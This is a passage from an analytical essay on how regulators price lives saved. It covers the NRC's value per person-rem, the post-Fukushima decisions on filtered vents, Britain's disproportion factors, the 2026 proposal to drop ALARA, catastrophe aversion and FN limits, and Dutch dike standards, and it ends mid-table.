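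In its 2022 report NUREG-1530, the NRC uses a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $9.0 million and the Environmental Protection Agency's cancer risk estimate of 5.8 in 10,000 per rem. Multiplying them gives $5,220 per person-rem, which the NRC rounds to $5,200 in 2014 dollars. At that risk, about 1,720 person-rem cause one expected death. A filter that spared each of 20,000 neighbors 0.01 rem a year would avert 200 person-rem and about 0.12 expected deaths annually, a yearly benefit worth about $1 million.

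The price covers only deaths from cancer. Analysts add property damage separately, and in 2022 the NRC was still writing guidance on how to value nonfatal cancers. The price also depends on the VSL, and would be about $8,200 using the Transportation Department's current VSL of $14.2 million.

The NRC's earlier values were less well supported. In 1975 it adopted $1,000 per person-rem as an interim measure, after finding no consensus among published values, which ranged from $10 to $980. In 1985 its staff decided that the same $1,000 also covered property damage. In 1995 the NRC removed property damage from the figure and raised it to $2,000, based on a VSL of $3 million.

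The interim $1,000 now applies only when plant owners decide whether to add equipment that would reduce routine releases below a few thousandths of a rem a year. At the current estimate of cancer risk, that amounts to $1.7 million per death averted, less than a fifth of the NRC's own VSL. To protect their workers, however, owners often choose to pay more than the official price, partly because skilled labor is scarce.

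### When the NRC may not consider cost

A backfit is a change to a plant, its design or its procedures that results from a new or revised NRC requirement. Under the backfit rule, the NRC can normally require a backfit only if it would substantially increase protection and the increase would justify the cost.

The NRC doesn't have to show that the benefits justify the cost when a change brings a plant into compliance with existing rules, when a change is needed for "adequate protection" of the public, or when the NRC redefines what counts as adequate. For adequate protection, it isn't allowed to consider cost at all, according to the NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, a 2012 staff paper. The reasoning is that the law entitles everyone to a basic level of safety, much as the dam agencies' limits do.

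A safety measure therefore does not have to meet the official price if the commissioners decide that it belongs to the basic level. After Fukushima, the NRC used this standard to order reliable vents for reactors similar in design to Fukushima's, and to require every plant to prepare for a long loss of power and cooling. The NRC issued these orders without weighing the cost, so nobody can infer a maximum price per life from them.

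### Filters for reactors like Fukushima's

The vents let steam and gas out of the containment building before the pressure breaks it. At Fukushima, operators struggled to open them. The American order of March 2012 covered 31 reactors at 20 sites, with the relatively small containments known as Mark I and Mark II. It was meant to help operators prevent a meltdown and did not require the vents to work after one.

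The staff then considered two further steps. Owners could strengthen the vents so that they would still work after the core had melted, at about $2 million per reactor. They could also add a filter to trap most of the radioactive material on its way out, which would bring the cost to $15 million. Many European reactors already had such filters.

The staff assumed that each reactor has a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of an accident in which a filter would help. In one simulated accident, the containment fails and people within 50 miles receive a total of 310,000 person-rem over the long term. At the current estimate of cancer risk, that dose would cause about 180 deaths. Weighting all the simulated accidents by their probability gave an expected dose of 10.2 person-rem a year without further work and 2.0 with a filter, a reduction of 8.2.

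To turn this into money, the staff used the price at the time, $2,000 per person-rem, over the 25 years that an average reactor had left on its license:

benefit = 8.2 × $2,000 × (1 − e^(−0.03 × 25))/0.03.

The last factor, 17.6, discounts the 25 years at 3%, so the benefit to public health is about $290,000 per reactor. The table adds the dose to workers and the property damage averted. The bottom row is calculated from the staff's figures and the current estimate of cancer risk.

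| Per reactor | Vents that work after a meltdown | Vents with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dose averted per year, public and workers | 4.6 person-rem | 8.8 person-rem |
| Value of that dose over 25 years | $161,000 | $309,000 |
| Damage averted outside the plant | $348,000 | $600,000 |
| Damage averted at the plant | $268,000 | $430,000 |
| Total benefit | $777,000 | $1.3 million |
| Total cost | $2.0 million | $16.1 million |
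| Net cost per life saved | $30 million | $170 million |

The filter's benefits covered only a twelfth of its cost, mainly because the accident is so unlikely. The benefits were also small because the staff expected most people living nearby to leave before receiving a large dose and to return only when the remaining radiation was low. Keeping people away for longer would mean fewer cancers but a larger economic loss.

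A higher price for radiation would not by itself have changed the result. At $5,200 per person-rem, the filter's benefits rise to $1.8 million, still far below its cost. The probability of the accident matters much more. To allow for uncertainty, the staff also tried a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000. The filter's benefits still fell $2.7 million short of its cost, although the benefits of vents without a filter easily exceeded theirs. With both the higher probability and the $5,200 price, the filter's benefits would have been about $18 million, slightly more than its cost.

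The size of the accident was also uncertain. The staff's main estimates assume that water in the containment would catch much of the radioactive material before it reached the vent. In a pessimistic simulation where the water caught little, a filter averted nearly 4 million person-rem in a single accident, and the total economic damage was $33 billion. At the same accident probability, the benefits would be $2.8 million for public health and $11.6 million for property, which together nearly cover the cost.

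### Why the staff recommended them anyway

The staff recommended that the commissioners order the filters. They conceded that the benefits they could quantify did not exceed the cost, and relied on considerations they had not converted into dollars. The most important was defense in depth, because the containment is the last barrier between a melted core and the public, and these containments are especially likely to fail in a severe accident. Others included the uncertainty of the estimates, the danger of hydrogen explosions, accidents at several reactors at once, and practice in other countries. The staff also argued that an order would bring filters into use soonest, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents*.

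This argument succeeds only if the unquantified benefits are worth at least $14.8 million per reactor, or more than 90% of the total. Some of these benefits are real. After Fukushima, for example, Japan shut down reactors far from the accident, and the staff's main estimate leaves out such losses. But others, such as uncertainty, could also weaken the argument, since the true probability of an accident may be lower than the staff assumed.

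Lawyers for several reactor owners made a similar objection to the commissioners. Stenger (2013), in *Backfitting Analysis for Filtered Vents for Mark I and II BWRs*, argued that the NRC had relied on such factors only for "softer" subjects that are hard to quantify, such as drug testing, security and emergency planning. Engineers can calculate the costs and benefits of a filter, and had done so many times. He also cited the staff's estimate that filters at all the plants would avert between 34 and 25,000 person-rem. If all the filters together cost $465 million, the low end of the staff's cost range, each life saved would cost between $32 million and $24 billion, before subtracting averted damage.

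Some in the industry also disputed the cost. They expected a filter to cost $30 million to $45 million per reactor, which would raise the net cost per life saved from $170 million to between $340 million and $500 million. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later judged the staff's cost estimate unreliable.

In March 2013 the commissioners decided against ordering filters. According to Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the NRC's chair, Allison Macfarlane, supported an order, while other commissioners preferred the slower process of writing a rule. Power Magazine, a trade publication, reported that many saw the decision as a victory for the industry. That June, the NRC ordered owners to make sure the vents would work after a meltdown. In August 2015 the commissioners told the staff to stop work on the filter rule (Kearney 2017, *Hardened Vents and Filtration*).

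### The price implied by the decision

The NRC required stronger vents, which cost about $30 million per life saved, but declined to require a filter as well. The filter would have cost another $14 million per reactor, net of averted damage, and saved an extra 0.0024 lives a year. Its marginal cost was about $325 million per life, nearly twice the average of $170 million in the table. These decisions suggest that the NRC was willing to pay somewhere between $30 million and $325 million to save a life.

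Judged by these figures, the commissioners accepted a cost per life saved more than three times the NRC's official VSL and refused one 36 times as high. These decisions are better evidence of what regulators will pay to save a life than most safety standards are, because the commissioners had an analysis of both steps. But the analysis did not state a cost per life, and the commissioners may have believed that the unquantified benefits, or the true chance of an accident, made the vents better value than the table suggests. If the probability of an accident were 1 in 5,000, the averted damage alone would exceed the cost of the vents.

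### Estimates from the cost of building reactors

Other estimates start from the cost of whole plants and are much higher. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, argued in his 1990 book *The Nuclear Energy Option* that the United States was spending $2.5 billion per life saved to make reactors safer. He blamed ever-stricter regulation for multiplying the cost of a plant. His estimate compares the added cost of construction with the small number of deaths that earlier risk studies had predicted.

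Estimates of what nuclear regulation spends per life saved are doubtful on both the cost and the number of lives saved. In a 2020 study of American plants in the journal *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising labor. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but only partly because of safety rules. Attributing the whole increase to safety rules therefore overstates the cost of what regulators required.

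The number of lives saved is even less certain. Suppose safety rules add $2 billion to the cost of a reactor and cut the yearly chance of a serious accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Spread over 50 years at 3.5%, the $2 billion comes to $85 million a year. The next table uses the two accidents from the staff's analysis of filters.

| Accident averted | Deaths | Property damage | Net cost per life saved |
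|---|---|---|---|
| 310,000 person-rem | 180 | $850 million | $5.3 billion |
| 4 million person-rem | 2,320 | $33 billion | $390 million |

The cost per life saved is 13 times higher with the smaller accident, although the rules and their effect on the probability are the same. Even the lower figure is 27 times the current American VSL. If the added cost led a utility to build a coal plant instead, the calculation would also have to include deaths from air pollution, and the rules might cause more deaths than they prevent. The estimates are too rough to establish the cost per life saved, but they support the view that some reactor safety measures have cost far more per life than governments usually pay.

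The filter estimates are a better guide to the NRC's decisions because they cover a single measure. A study of construction costs combines measures that were cheap and effective with others that were expensive and ineffective. For this reason, Tammy Tengs and colleagues compared measures one at a time in their 1995 survey of hundreds of ways to save lives.

### Britain's test of gross disproportion

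Owners of British nuclear plants have the same ALARP duty as other British employers, so the amount they must spend to avert a unit of radiation dose depends on the disproportion factor. Britain has no fixed price per unit of dose that decides whether a safety measure is required.

The law doesn't set that factor. HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis points to the factors used at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, which reported in 1987. They were 2 for low risks to the public, up to 3 for risks to workers, and 10 for high risks. With HSE's 2001 benchmark of £1 million per death averted, an owner would have to spend up to £2 million per life when the public's risk is low and £10 million when it is high. A measure that costs £50,000 a year and saves an expected 0.01 lives a year costs £5 million per life, so an owner would have to adopt it when the risk is high but could leave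 it out when the risk is low.

In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the British government had set up under the economist John Fingleton, argued that regulators and companies had become so averse to risk that they spent large sums on very small improvements in safety. It made 47 recommendations for simpler and more proportionate regulation.

The word "grossly" probably explains only part of the problem. Replacing a factor of 10 with a factor of 1 would let owners leave out measures that cost between one and ten times their benefit. Owners could already leave out a measure like the American filter, whose last step costs 36 times the VSL. If British plants do contain measures with costs that far above their benefits, someone probably adopted them without applying the test. HSE doesn't let owners use a cost-benefit analysis to argue against established good practice, so a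 measure that becomes standard in the industry can be required without passing the cost test, much like measures needed for "adequate protection" in the United States.

Defenders of the factor can reply that nuclear risk may be ten or more times the estimate, as the neglected tsunami hazard at Fukushima showed. Spending several times the calculated benefit is then reasonable insurance. This argument is stronger for rare accidents than for small routine doses, which inspectors can measure.

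### The American proposal to drop ALARA

American law has a similar-sounding principle for radiation, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). It requires all users of radioactive material, including hospitals, to make every reasonable effort to keep doses below the legal limits, taking cost into account. In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing it.

The proposal responds to Executive Order 14300, which in May 2025 questioned the NRC's linear model and told the agency to reconsider ALARA and consider fixed limits instead. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026) explain in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* that the NRC kept the linear model because the evidence does not support a dose below which radiation is safe. Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that the NRC sees no alternative with enough scientific support that is ready for use in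 regulation.

The annual limits would also stay at 5 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for the public. The NRC would replace ALARA below those limits with a "graded approach," in which owners must do more as doses get closer to the limit.

| Expected yearly dose | What the owner must or may do |
|---|---|
| Worker, above 0.1 rem | Train the worker |
| Worker, above 0.5 rem | Monitor the worker's dose |
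| Worker, above 5 rem | Use an extension, up to 10 rem in one year and 25 rem over five |
| Public, below 0.025 rem | No analysis needed |
| Public, 0.025 rem or more | Compare the cost and benefit of further protection |

The training and monitoring rules already exist. The larger change would let an owner decline a protective measure by showing that it costs too much, and the NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable price. If new shielding spared each of 200 workers 0.05 rem a year, it would avert 10 person-rem a year, worth $52,000, so the owner could decline it if it cost $100,000 a year. In principle ALARA already allowed this, but the NRC says that inspectors and companies came to treat it as a duty to reduce doses whenever they could, with no reasonable stopping point.

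NRC chairman Ho Nieh compares ALARA to a rule that drivers must stay under 55 miles an hour and also drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. Health physicist Emily Caffrey told Texas Public Radio (*Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, 2026) that ALARA was a fair idea but forced companies into increasingly strict measures. The American Nuclear Society has also complained that companies minimize doses when they should balance costs and benefits.

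Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that without ALARA, companies will lose the incentive to keep up the practices that protect workers and the public. The NRC's own figures give his concern some support. At a risk of 5.8 in 10,000 per rem, a worker who receives the full 5 rem in a year has about a 1 in 345 chance of dying of cancer from that year's dose, nearly three times HSE's upper limit for a worker's yearly risk. The dose limits alone are therefore not very strict, and further protection has depended on ALARA and industry practice. According to McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, the NRC expects that practice to continue, and Nieh does not foresee major changes at existing large reactors.

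Some specialists take a middle position. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, told Nuclear News that she favors the graded approach (*A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, 2026). But she would monitor individual workers from 0.1 rem, and she doesn't see how the NRC can extend the annual limit without considering a worker's lifetime dose.

The proposal would also relax the constraint on radioactive releases from 0.010 to 0.025 rem a year. The NRC estimates that 70 years of exposure at the new level would give a person a 0.09% chance of a fatal cancer, compared with 0.04% at the current level. Owners who exceed the new level would have to consider corrective action, but only if it is worth its cost.

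The expected savings are small, at an NRC estimate of $9.5 million a year for the industry and about $1 million for federal and state regulators. At $5,200 per person-rem, an increase of about 2,000 person-rem a year would offset the savings. That is equivalent to an extra 0.02 rem for each of 100,000 people, and would be expected to cause a little over one death a year. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University who broadly supports the NRC's approach, calls the savings "quite small" and warns that workers might demand higher pay if their doses rose. Supporters expect larger gains from faster design and licensing of new reactors, which the NRC's estimate may not include.

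The Energy Department has already dropped ALARA for the reactors it oversees. Comments on the NRC's proposal closed on August 31, 2026, and Texas Public Radio reported that the rule could take effect early in 2027. The NRC has since completed other rules under the same executive order, including one on licensing hearings that National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) dates to November 3. By mid-November, the NRC had apparently not issued a final radiation rule.

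## Whether rules pay more per life when many could die at once

The NRC ordered vents that cost about $30 million per life saved, more than three times its own value of a statistical life (VSL). A common explanation for such high costs is that a reactor accident could kill many people at once. In 1975 the NRC wrote that the public seemed readier to accept many small accidents than a few severe ones, even when the small ones did more harm in total.

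Economists use the term catastrophe aversion for a preference that would lead regulators to pay more, at the margin, to avert one expected death when many people could die at once. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines it by comparing risks with the same number of expected deaths. Suppose one hazard kills exactly 10 people every year, and another has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 1,000. Both kill 10 people a year on average. Someone who would pay more to eliminate the second hazard is catastrophe averse, and someone who would pay the same for either is neutral. Someone who would pay more to eliminate the first is "catastrophe accepting," a common attitude.

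### What a fair comparison needs

Testing whether rules pay more per life for reactor safety than for road safety requires marginal costs for both. In the earlier example of the coastal town, two flood barriers cost $15 million per life on average, but the second alone cost $106 million. Comparing an average cost for roads with a marginal cost for reactors could show a premium for reactor safety even if regulators in both fields stopped adding protection at the same marginal cost per life.

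The comparison also has to treat property damage the same way on both sides. Subtracting the damage that the NRC's vents would avert lowers their cost from about $43 million per life saved to $30 million.

The hardest part of answering this question is separating the effect of the number of deaths from the other differences between a reactor accident and a car crash. Many people dread radiation, and a plant's neighbors can't control the risk the way drivers partly can. If regulators pay more per life for these reasons, they will seem to be paying more because many could die at once. The ideal test would compare accidents of the same kind that differ only in how many people die. Regulators' decisions rarely allow this comparison, but surveys can include it.

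### How steep FN limits are

Most cost-benefit analyses use an official value per life that is no higher when many people could die at once. Analysts multiply the expected deaths by the value of a statistical life (VSL), so averting a 1 in 100 chance of 1,000 deaths is worth as much as averting 10 certain deaths. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's dollar value per person-rem works the same way, as does the value of a death in the Dutch flood analysis. A limit on the frequency of large accidents can still require more spending per life saved.

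TU Delft gives the general formula for an FN limit:

F(N) ≤ C/N^α,

where F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, C sets the height of the limit and α its steepness. On an FN graph with logarithmic scales, the limit is a straight line with a slope of −α. TU Delft calls a limit with α = 1 risk neutral and one with α = 2 risk averse. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills 1,000 people must be 100 times rarer than one that kills 10. With a slope of −2, it must be 10,000 times rarer.

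HSE's criterion for industrial sites is a single point, a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of 50 or more deaths, so a line of either slope can pass through it. The next table extends the criterion along both lines and shows what each implies about cost, assuming that every tenfold cut in the chance of an accident costs a site £1 million a year.

| | Slope of −1 | Slope of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for 10 or more deaths | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
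| Limit for 1,000 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Cost per life of the last tenfold cut, site where 10 could die | £11 million | £2.2 million |
| Cost per life of the last tenfold cut, site where 1,000 could die | £11 million | £220 million |

Under the line with a slope of −1, the smaller site has to cut its risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, which saves 0.09 expected lives a year. The larger site has to cut its risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, which also saves 0.09. Both pay the same per life, although the larger accident has to be much rarer. Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that a single accident at any point on such a line carries the same risk.

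Under the steeper line, the last cut saves 0.45 lives a year at the smaller site and only 0.0045 at the larger one. The larger site therefore pays 100 times as much per life. In general, with the same cost for each tenfold cut, the price per life rises with

(N₂/N₁)^(α − 1),

where N₁ and N₂ are the deaths in the smaller and larger accidents.

The American dam agencies use a slope of −1, so their limits include no premium up to 1,000 deaths. Above that number, the Bureau of Reclamation stops tightening its threshold, so on the same cost assumption it requires less spending per life at dams where more than 1,000 people could die. The Dutch guideline for industrial sites uses a slope of −2, which includes a premium. But a limit indicates spending per life only where owners have to spend money to meet it, and the amount also depends on the actual cost of each reduction in risk.

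### HSE's disproportion factors

British safety law can also require owners to spend more per life saved, because HSE expects the disproportion factor to rise with both individual and societal risk. Under the Sizewell B factors of 2 for low public risks and 10 for high ones, an owner would have to spend up to five times as much per life where the risk is high.

The factor depends on the level of risk as well as on how many people could die together, so it isn't purely a premium for mass deaths. The risk to one family living beside a dangerous plant could justify a high factor even if an accident would kill nobody else. HSE doesn't say how much of the factor comes from societal risk. According to an HSE paper from 2004, posted by the pipeline operators' association UKOPA (2025), HSE has no formula for deciding when a cost is grossly disproportionate, and the courts have given no authoritative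 guidance, so inspectors have to judge each case.

In a circular on ALARP, HSE distinguishes societal risk from "societal concern," meaning the political and social consequences of an accident. Its example is the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London, which killed about 30 people, led to a public inquiry and imposed heavy costs on HSE. Owners must include societal risk when comparing costs and benefits, but HSE considers societal concern when it develops regulations. If public alarm after a disaster leads to stricter rules, owners will pay more per life whatever disproportion factor they use.

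### What life-saving measures cost

Comparing safety programs might show whether governments pay more per life to prevent mass deaths. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995), the best-known attempt, collected published estimates for 587 measures in the United States and adjusted them to make them more comparable. The median cost per year of life saved was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. If preventing a death saves 40 years of life, the overall median comes to about $1.7 million per life and the median for toxic substances to $112 million, without discounting.

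This pattern gives little support to the idea that rules cost more per life when many people could die at once. Toxic substances usually kill people one at a time, often through cancer many years after exposure. If governments really did pay the most per life to control them, dread of cancer or anger at involuntary exposure would explain it better than fear of mass deaths.

But the legal scholar Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found that nine of the ten most expensive measures were controls on toxic substances, and that regulators had put none of the nine into effect. No agency ever proposed the most expensive, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved. Agencies often rejected such measures because of their cost, so their costs are evidence of what governments refused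 to pay.

Tengs and John Graham, who had supervised the survey, used 185 of the measures in a second study. They concluded that the United States could save 60,200 more lives a year by moving money from expensive measures to cheap ones. Heinzerling found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had implemented only 11 of the 90 environmental measures in that study. Tengs replied that, according to experts she had interviewed, measures could be implemented to some extent without a regulation. Heinzerling doubted that firms would spend such large sums voluntarily. Her objection is clearly right in at least one case, because the study treated a ban on asbestos products as fully implemented although a court had overturned it.

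The nuclear entries have a further problem. Puskin and Bunger (1996), both of the EPA, reported in a letter about the survey that errors copied from a secondary source had greatly inflated the cost of two controls on radioactive emissions, one for plants in the uranium fuel cycle and the other for facilities licensed by the NRC. Both controls concern routine releases, so even correct figures wouldn't show what the government pays to prevent a meltdown.

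The White House budget office (OMB) has published similar lists. In 1992 it ranked 50 regulations that cost from several hundred thousand to billions of dollars per life saved. A later list covers ten regulations from 1995 to 2000. The wide range of costs shows that governments are inconsistent. Testing whether they pay more per life when many could die at once would also require sorting the measures by how many people each accident would kill.

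The cost per life saved can also be high where few people would die together. In the earlier example of a New Zealand shop, strengthening the building costs NZ$75 million per life saved, although a collapse would cause an average of 0.5 deaths. One earthquake could bring down many such shops, but the law applied a strength standard to each building separately, regardless of how many others could collapse at the same time.

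### What people say they want

Surveys can keep the type of accident the same and vary only how many people die in each one. In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate Underground accidents. Only 20% thought so, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Asked how to spend a fixed safety budget, 23% preferred to prevent large accidents.

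The respondents did want to pay substantially more for safety on the Underground than on the roads. Jones-Lee and Loomes traced all of this premium to control, voluntariness and responsibility rather than to the possibility of a large accident. Someone who compared only the total values for the two kinds of transport could easily have mistaken the premium for aversion to catastrophes.

Earlier American research had similar results. In Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), several hundred students chose whether to make single-death or 300-death accidents less frequent. More than 70% chose the single-death accidents, even though making the larger ones less frequent would have reduced expected deaths by 10%.

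Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of this kind. They classify 13 as showing catastrophe acceptance, three as showing catastrophe aversion and three as mixed. Some of the studies used much larger losses of life. In a 1983 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, with losses of between 100 and 100,000 lives, at least 70% of participants preferred a gamble that might kill more people to a certain loss equal to the gamble's expected deaths.

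A simple count of experiments overstates the evidence for acceptance, because several of them changed fairness as well as scale. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked 53 people to distribute a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone the same dose, leaving each islander with a 10% chance of dying, or give it all to half the islanders, who would then have a 5% chance while the others had 15%. All but one chose equal doses. The expected number of deaths is 10 either way. Equal doses are technically the more catastrophic choice because the death toll varies more, but its standard deviation is 3.00 compared with 2.96 for unequal doses, so people almost certainly chose on the basis of fairness.

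People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs for an epidemic that would otherwise kill 600 people, one with a certain result and one that was a gamble. When they described the results as lives saved, 72% chose the certain result, but only 22% did when the same results were described as deaths. James Druckman later gave people both descriptions at once, and 43% chose the certain result. A regulator can't base a premium on such answers without first deciding which wording to trust.

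Two of the studies that did find aversion are also hard to interpret. In one, 22 senior French officials compared accidents that killed 10, 100 and 1,000 people, and showed strong aversion to the larger ones. The officials were responsible for local safety, so they may have been thinking about what would happen to them after a disaster. In the other, Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues offered people policies to reduce deaths from fossil-fuel and nuclear power. Respondents concentrated on how many people a nuclear accident could kill and paid little attention to its probability. Because the large accident was also the nuclear one, dread of radiation could explain this focus.

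More recent experiments on road accidents avoid that problem. In a 2010 study, Christoph Rheinberger varied the number of accidents and the deaths in each, then estimated how people weighed the two. His results imply that the harm of an accident that kills N people grows with N^0.84, so one that kills six counts about as much as 4.5 single deaths. A Swedish survey by Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues (2012) found that the public preferred to prevent frequent single-death accidents. Among public administrators, about 40% favored preventing large accidents, 40% favored preventing small ones and the rest were indifferent.

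All these choices were hypothetical, and researchers usually told people to ignore the wider harm to society. Most of the questions also involved fewer than 1,000 people. The answers are good evidence that the public doesn't want to spend more per life to prevent a train crash that kills 30, but weak evidence about a disaster that could destroy a city.

### Whether there should be a premium

The strongest reason to pay more per life is that a large disaster can do harm that the same number of separate deaths would not. It can break up a town, and an extreme disaster could destroy the courts, insurers and governments that people would rely on to recover. The law professor Cass Sunstein compares a certain loss of 200 lives with a one in a million chance of losing 200 million. Expected deaths are 200 in both cases, but he argues that the government should give priority to the second, because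 losing most of a country's population is far worse than a million separate losses of 200 people. He also thinks people tend to neglect very unlikely risks. If so, their lack of concern in surveys may be a mistake rather than a considered preference.

This argument supports a premium only where a disaster is large enough to cause that kind of damage. An accident that kills ten people does not destroy a country's institutions, yet on the earlier cost assumption, a limit with a slope of −2 makes each of those deaths ten times as expensive to avert as a death in an accident that kills one person. The number of deaths is also a poor measure of disruption. Fukushima displaced a large population but caused no prompt deaths from radiation among the plant's neighbors, so giving such deaths extra weight would not have accounted for the displacement. Regulators would do better to estimate the cost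 of displacement and lost services directly.

In a related objection, Slovic and his colleagues argue that no function of the number of deaths describes an accident's effect on society, because people also treat accidents as signals of future trouble. People may learn nothing new from a crash that kills many on a familiar road, but a small accident in a poorly understood technology may lead them to expect worse. A premium based on the number of deaths would be too high for the crash and too low for the small accident.

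Grief can be a reason for or against a premium on deaths that happen together. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and have a choice of four planes, one of which is defective. If they fly separately, one will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 1 in 4 chance that all four die and a 3 in 4 chance that nobody does. Expected deaths are the same either way, but Schelling thought the family should fly together. The US President and Vice President, however, avoid flying together because the country would suffer more from losing both at once. A dam failure may kill whole families, but the victims will also have relatives and friends elsewhere, so Schelling's argument applies only in part.

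The decision theorist Ralph Keeney showed that avoiding catastrophes can conflict with sharing risk equally. If two workers each face an independent 10% chance of dying, there is a 1% chance that both die. If the employer instead gives all the dangerous work to one of them, raising that worker's chance of dying to 20%, expected deaths stay at 0.2 but there is no chance that both die. A catastrophe-averse regulator should prefer this arrangement, which most people would consider unfair.

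Keeney assumed independent risks, and defenders of a premium can object that the people below a dam would die from the same flood. But according to *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2018), the conflict between a premium and equal risks also arises with dependent risks, as long as shifting risk from the more exposed person to the less exposed one doesn't make their fates less correlated. Keeney's result doesn't prove that a premium is wrong, but a regulator who wants one may have to accept less equal risks.

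Paying a premium at one site also leaves less money to save lives at others. At the prices in the table for a slope of −2, the last £220 million spent at the larger site saves one expected life, while the same money spent at sites like the smaller one would save 100. Anyone who justifies the premium by the extra social harm a disaster does has to hold that avoiding this harm is worth the other 99 expected lives.

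*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) raises a separate objection to putting the premium in an FN limit, arguing that such limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. The test depends only on the worst point of each site's curve. Under the table's limit with a slope of −1, a site with a 1 in 9,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people fails, because the limit is 1 in 10,000, although its expected deaths are only 0.011 a year. A site whose risk follows the limit from 10 deaths to 1,000, like the dam in the earlier example, passes with five times as many expected deaths.

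Evans and Verlander would replace the limit with a rule to minimize expected "disutility," or average harm. A regulator would give each possible accident a weight, such as N^α for one that kills N people, multiply it by the accident's probability and add up the results. With α = 1, the total is the expected number of deaths. With α = 1.2, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as about 4,000 single deaths, so the regulator would spend about four times as much per life saved as it would to prevent a single death. With α = 2, the accident counts as much as a million single deaths, and the regulator would spend 1,000 times as much per life. The regulator would still have to choose α, but that choice would be more open to challenge than the slope of a line on a logarithmic graph usually is.

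## Whether a standard shows what a society is willing to pay

A regulator who publicly chose a value for α would be stating how much extra to pay to prevent mass deaths. Few regulators do this, so analysts infer the amount from the standards' cost per life saved.

There is a good case for reading a standard as a sign of what a society is willing to pay. Survey respondents pay nothing, and their answers can reverse when the wording changes, but building a dike costs real money. In a November 2023 letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat reported that the Dutch State and the regional water boards together put €450 million a year into reinforcing dikes. About 9 million people live on land that could flood, so this comes to about €50 a year for each of them. The standards are public, and the bodies that enact them answer to voters, directly or through ministers. Most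 standards also last for decades, so each new government has a chance to change them.

Inferring willingness to pay from a standard works best where officials considered a further safety measure and then adopted or rejected it, as the Dutch government did in 2012 and the NRC did with vents and filters. Few standards have such a clear history. For the others, the inferred amount can be well above or below what people would pay.

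### Standards calculated from a price

The Dutch analysts assumed a VSL of about €7 million when they calculated their standards, so anyone who infers a price from those standards will simply recover that assumption. Van Dantzig doubled V to cover lives and "control", and a price inferred from his results would likewise reflect that doubling.

The €7 million figure came from a survey. It is equivalent to a person paying €63 a year to cut their yearly chance of dying in a flood from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. Where the economic criterion sets the Dutch standard, the "revealed" price therefore reflects survey answers that were fed into a model.

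This circularity doesn't by itself raise or lower the price, but it carries over any bias in the survey. That bias is probably upward, because respondents don't have to pay the €63. The circularity also makes the standard seem to confirm the survey, though the two are not independent evidence.

A defender can reply that parliament saw the analysis and was free to reject it. Parliament also limited each person's yearly risk of death to 1 in 100,000, a limit that did not come from the cost-benefit analysis. In eastern Zuid-Beveland, that limit requires a flood probability of about 1 in 2,400, while the economic optimum is 1 in 1,100. The last euro spent on the dike prevents one euro of expected loss at the optimum, but only 46 cents at a standard 2.2 times as strict. If deaths account for 30% of the loss, those 46 cents consist of 32 cents of other damage and 14 cents' worth of deaths. After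 subtracting the other damage, the cost is about €35 million per life saved. If deaths account for half the loss, it is about €24 million.

These prices are three to five times the one the analysts assumed, so they are not just that assumption restated. But parliament adopted the limit to give everyone a basic level of safety, and there is no sign that it considered what the last life saved in Zuid-Beveland would cost.

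### Standards that follow disasters

After a disaster, experts may raise their estimate of the hazard, or people may care more about it. Only the second is a change in willingness to pay. The coastal town's second barrier cost $106 million per life because it cut the chance of a flood only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. If engineers learned from a flood that both chances were ten times higher, the same barrier would cost $6 million per life, and the town could build it without valuing lives any more than before. If the estimates stayed the same and the town built it anyway, its willingness to pay must have risen above $106 million per life.

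Many of the main rules did follow accidents, often within a few years.

| Accident | Rule or program that followed | What experts knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch flood, February 1953 | 10,000-year water level, October 1955 | An engineer had plotted how often the sea reached each height in 1939 |
| Teton Dam, June 1976 | National dam inspections, 1978 to 1981 | Congress had created the inspection program in 1972 |
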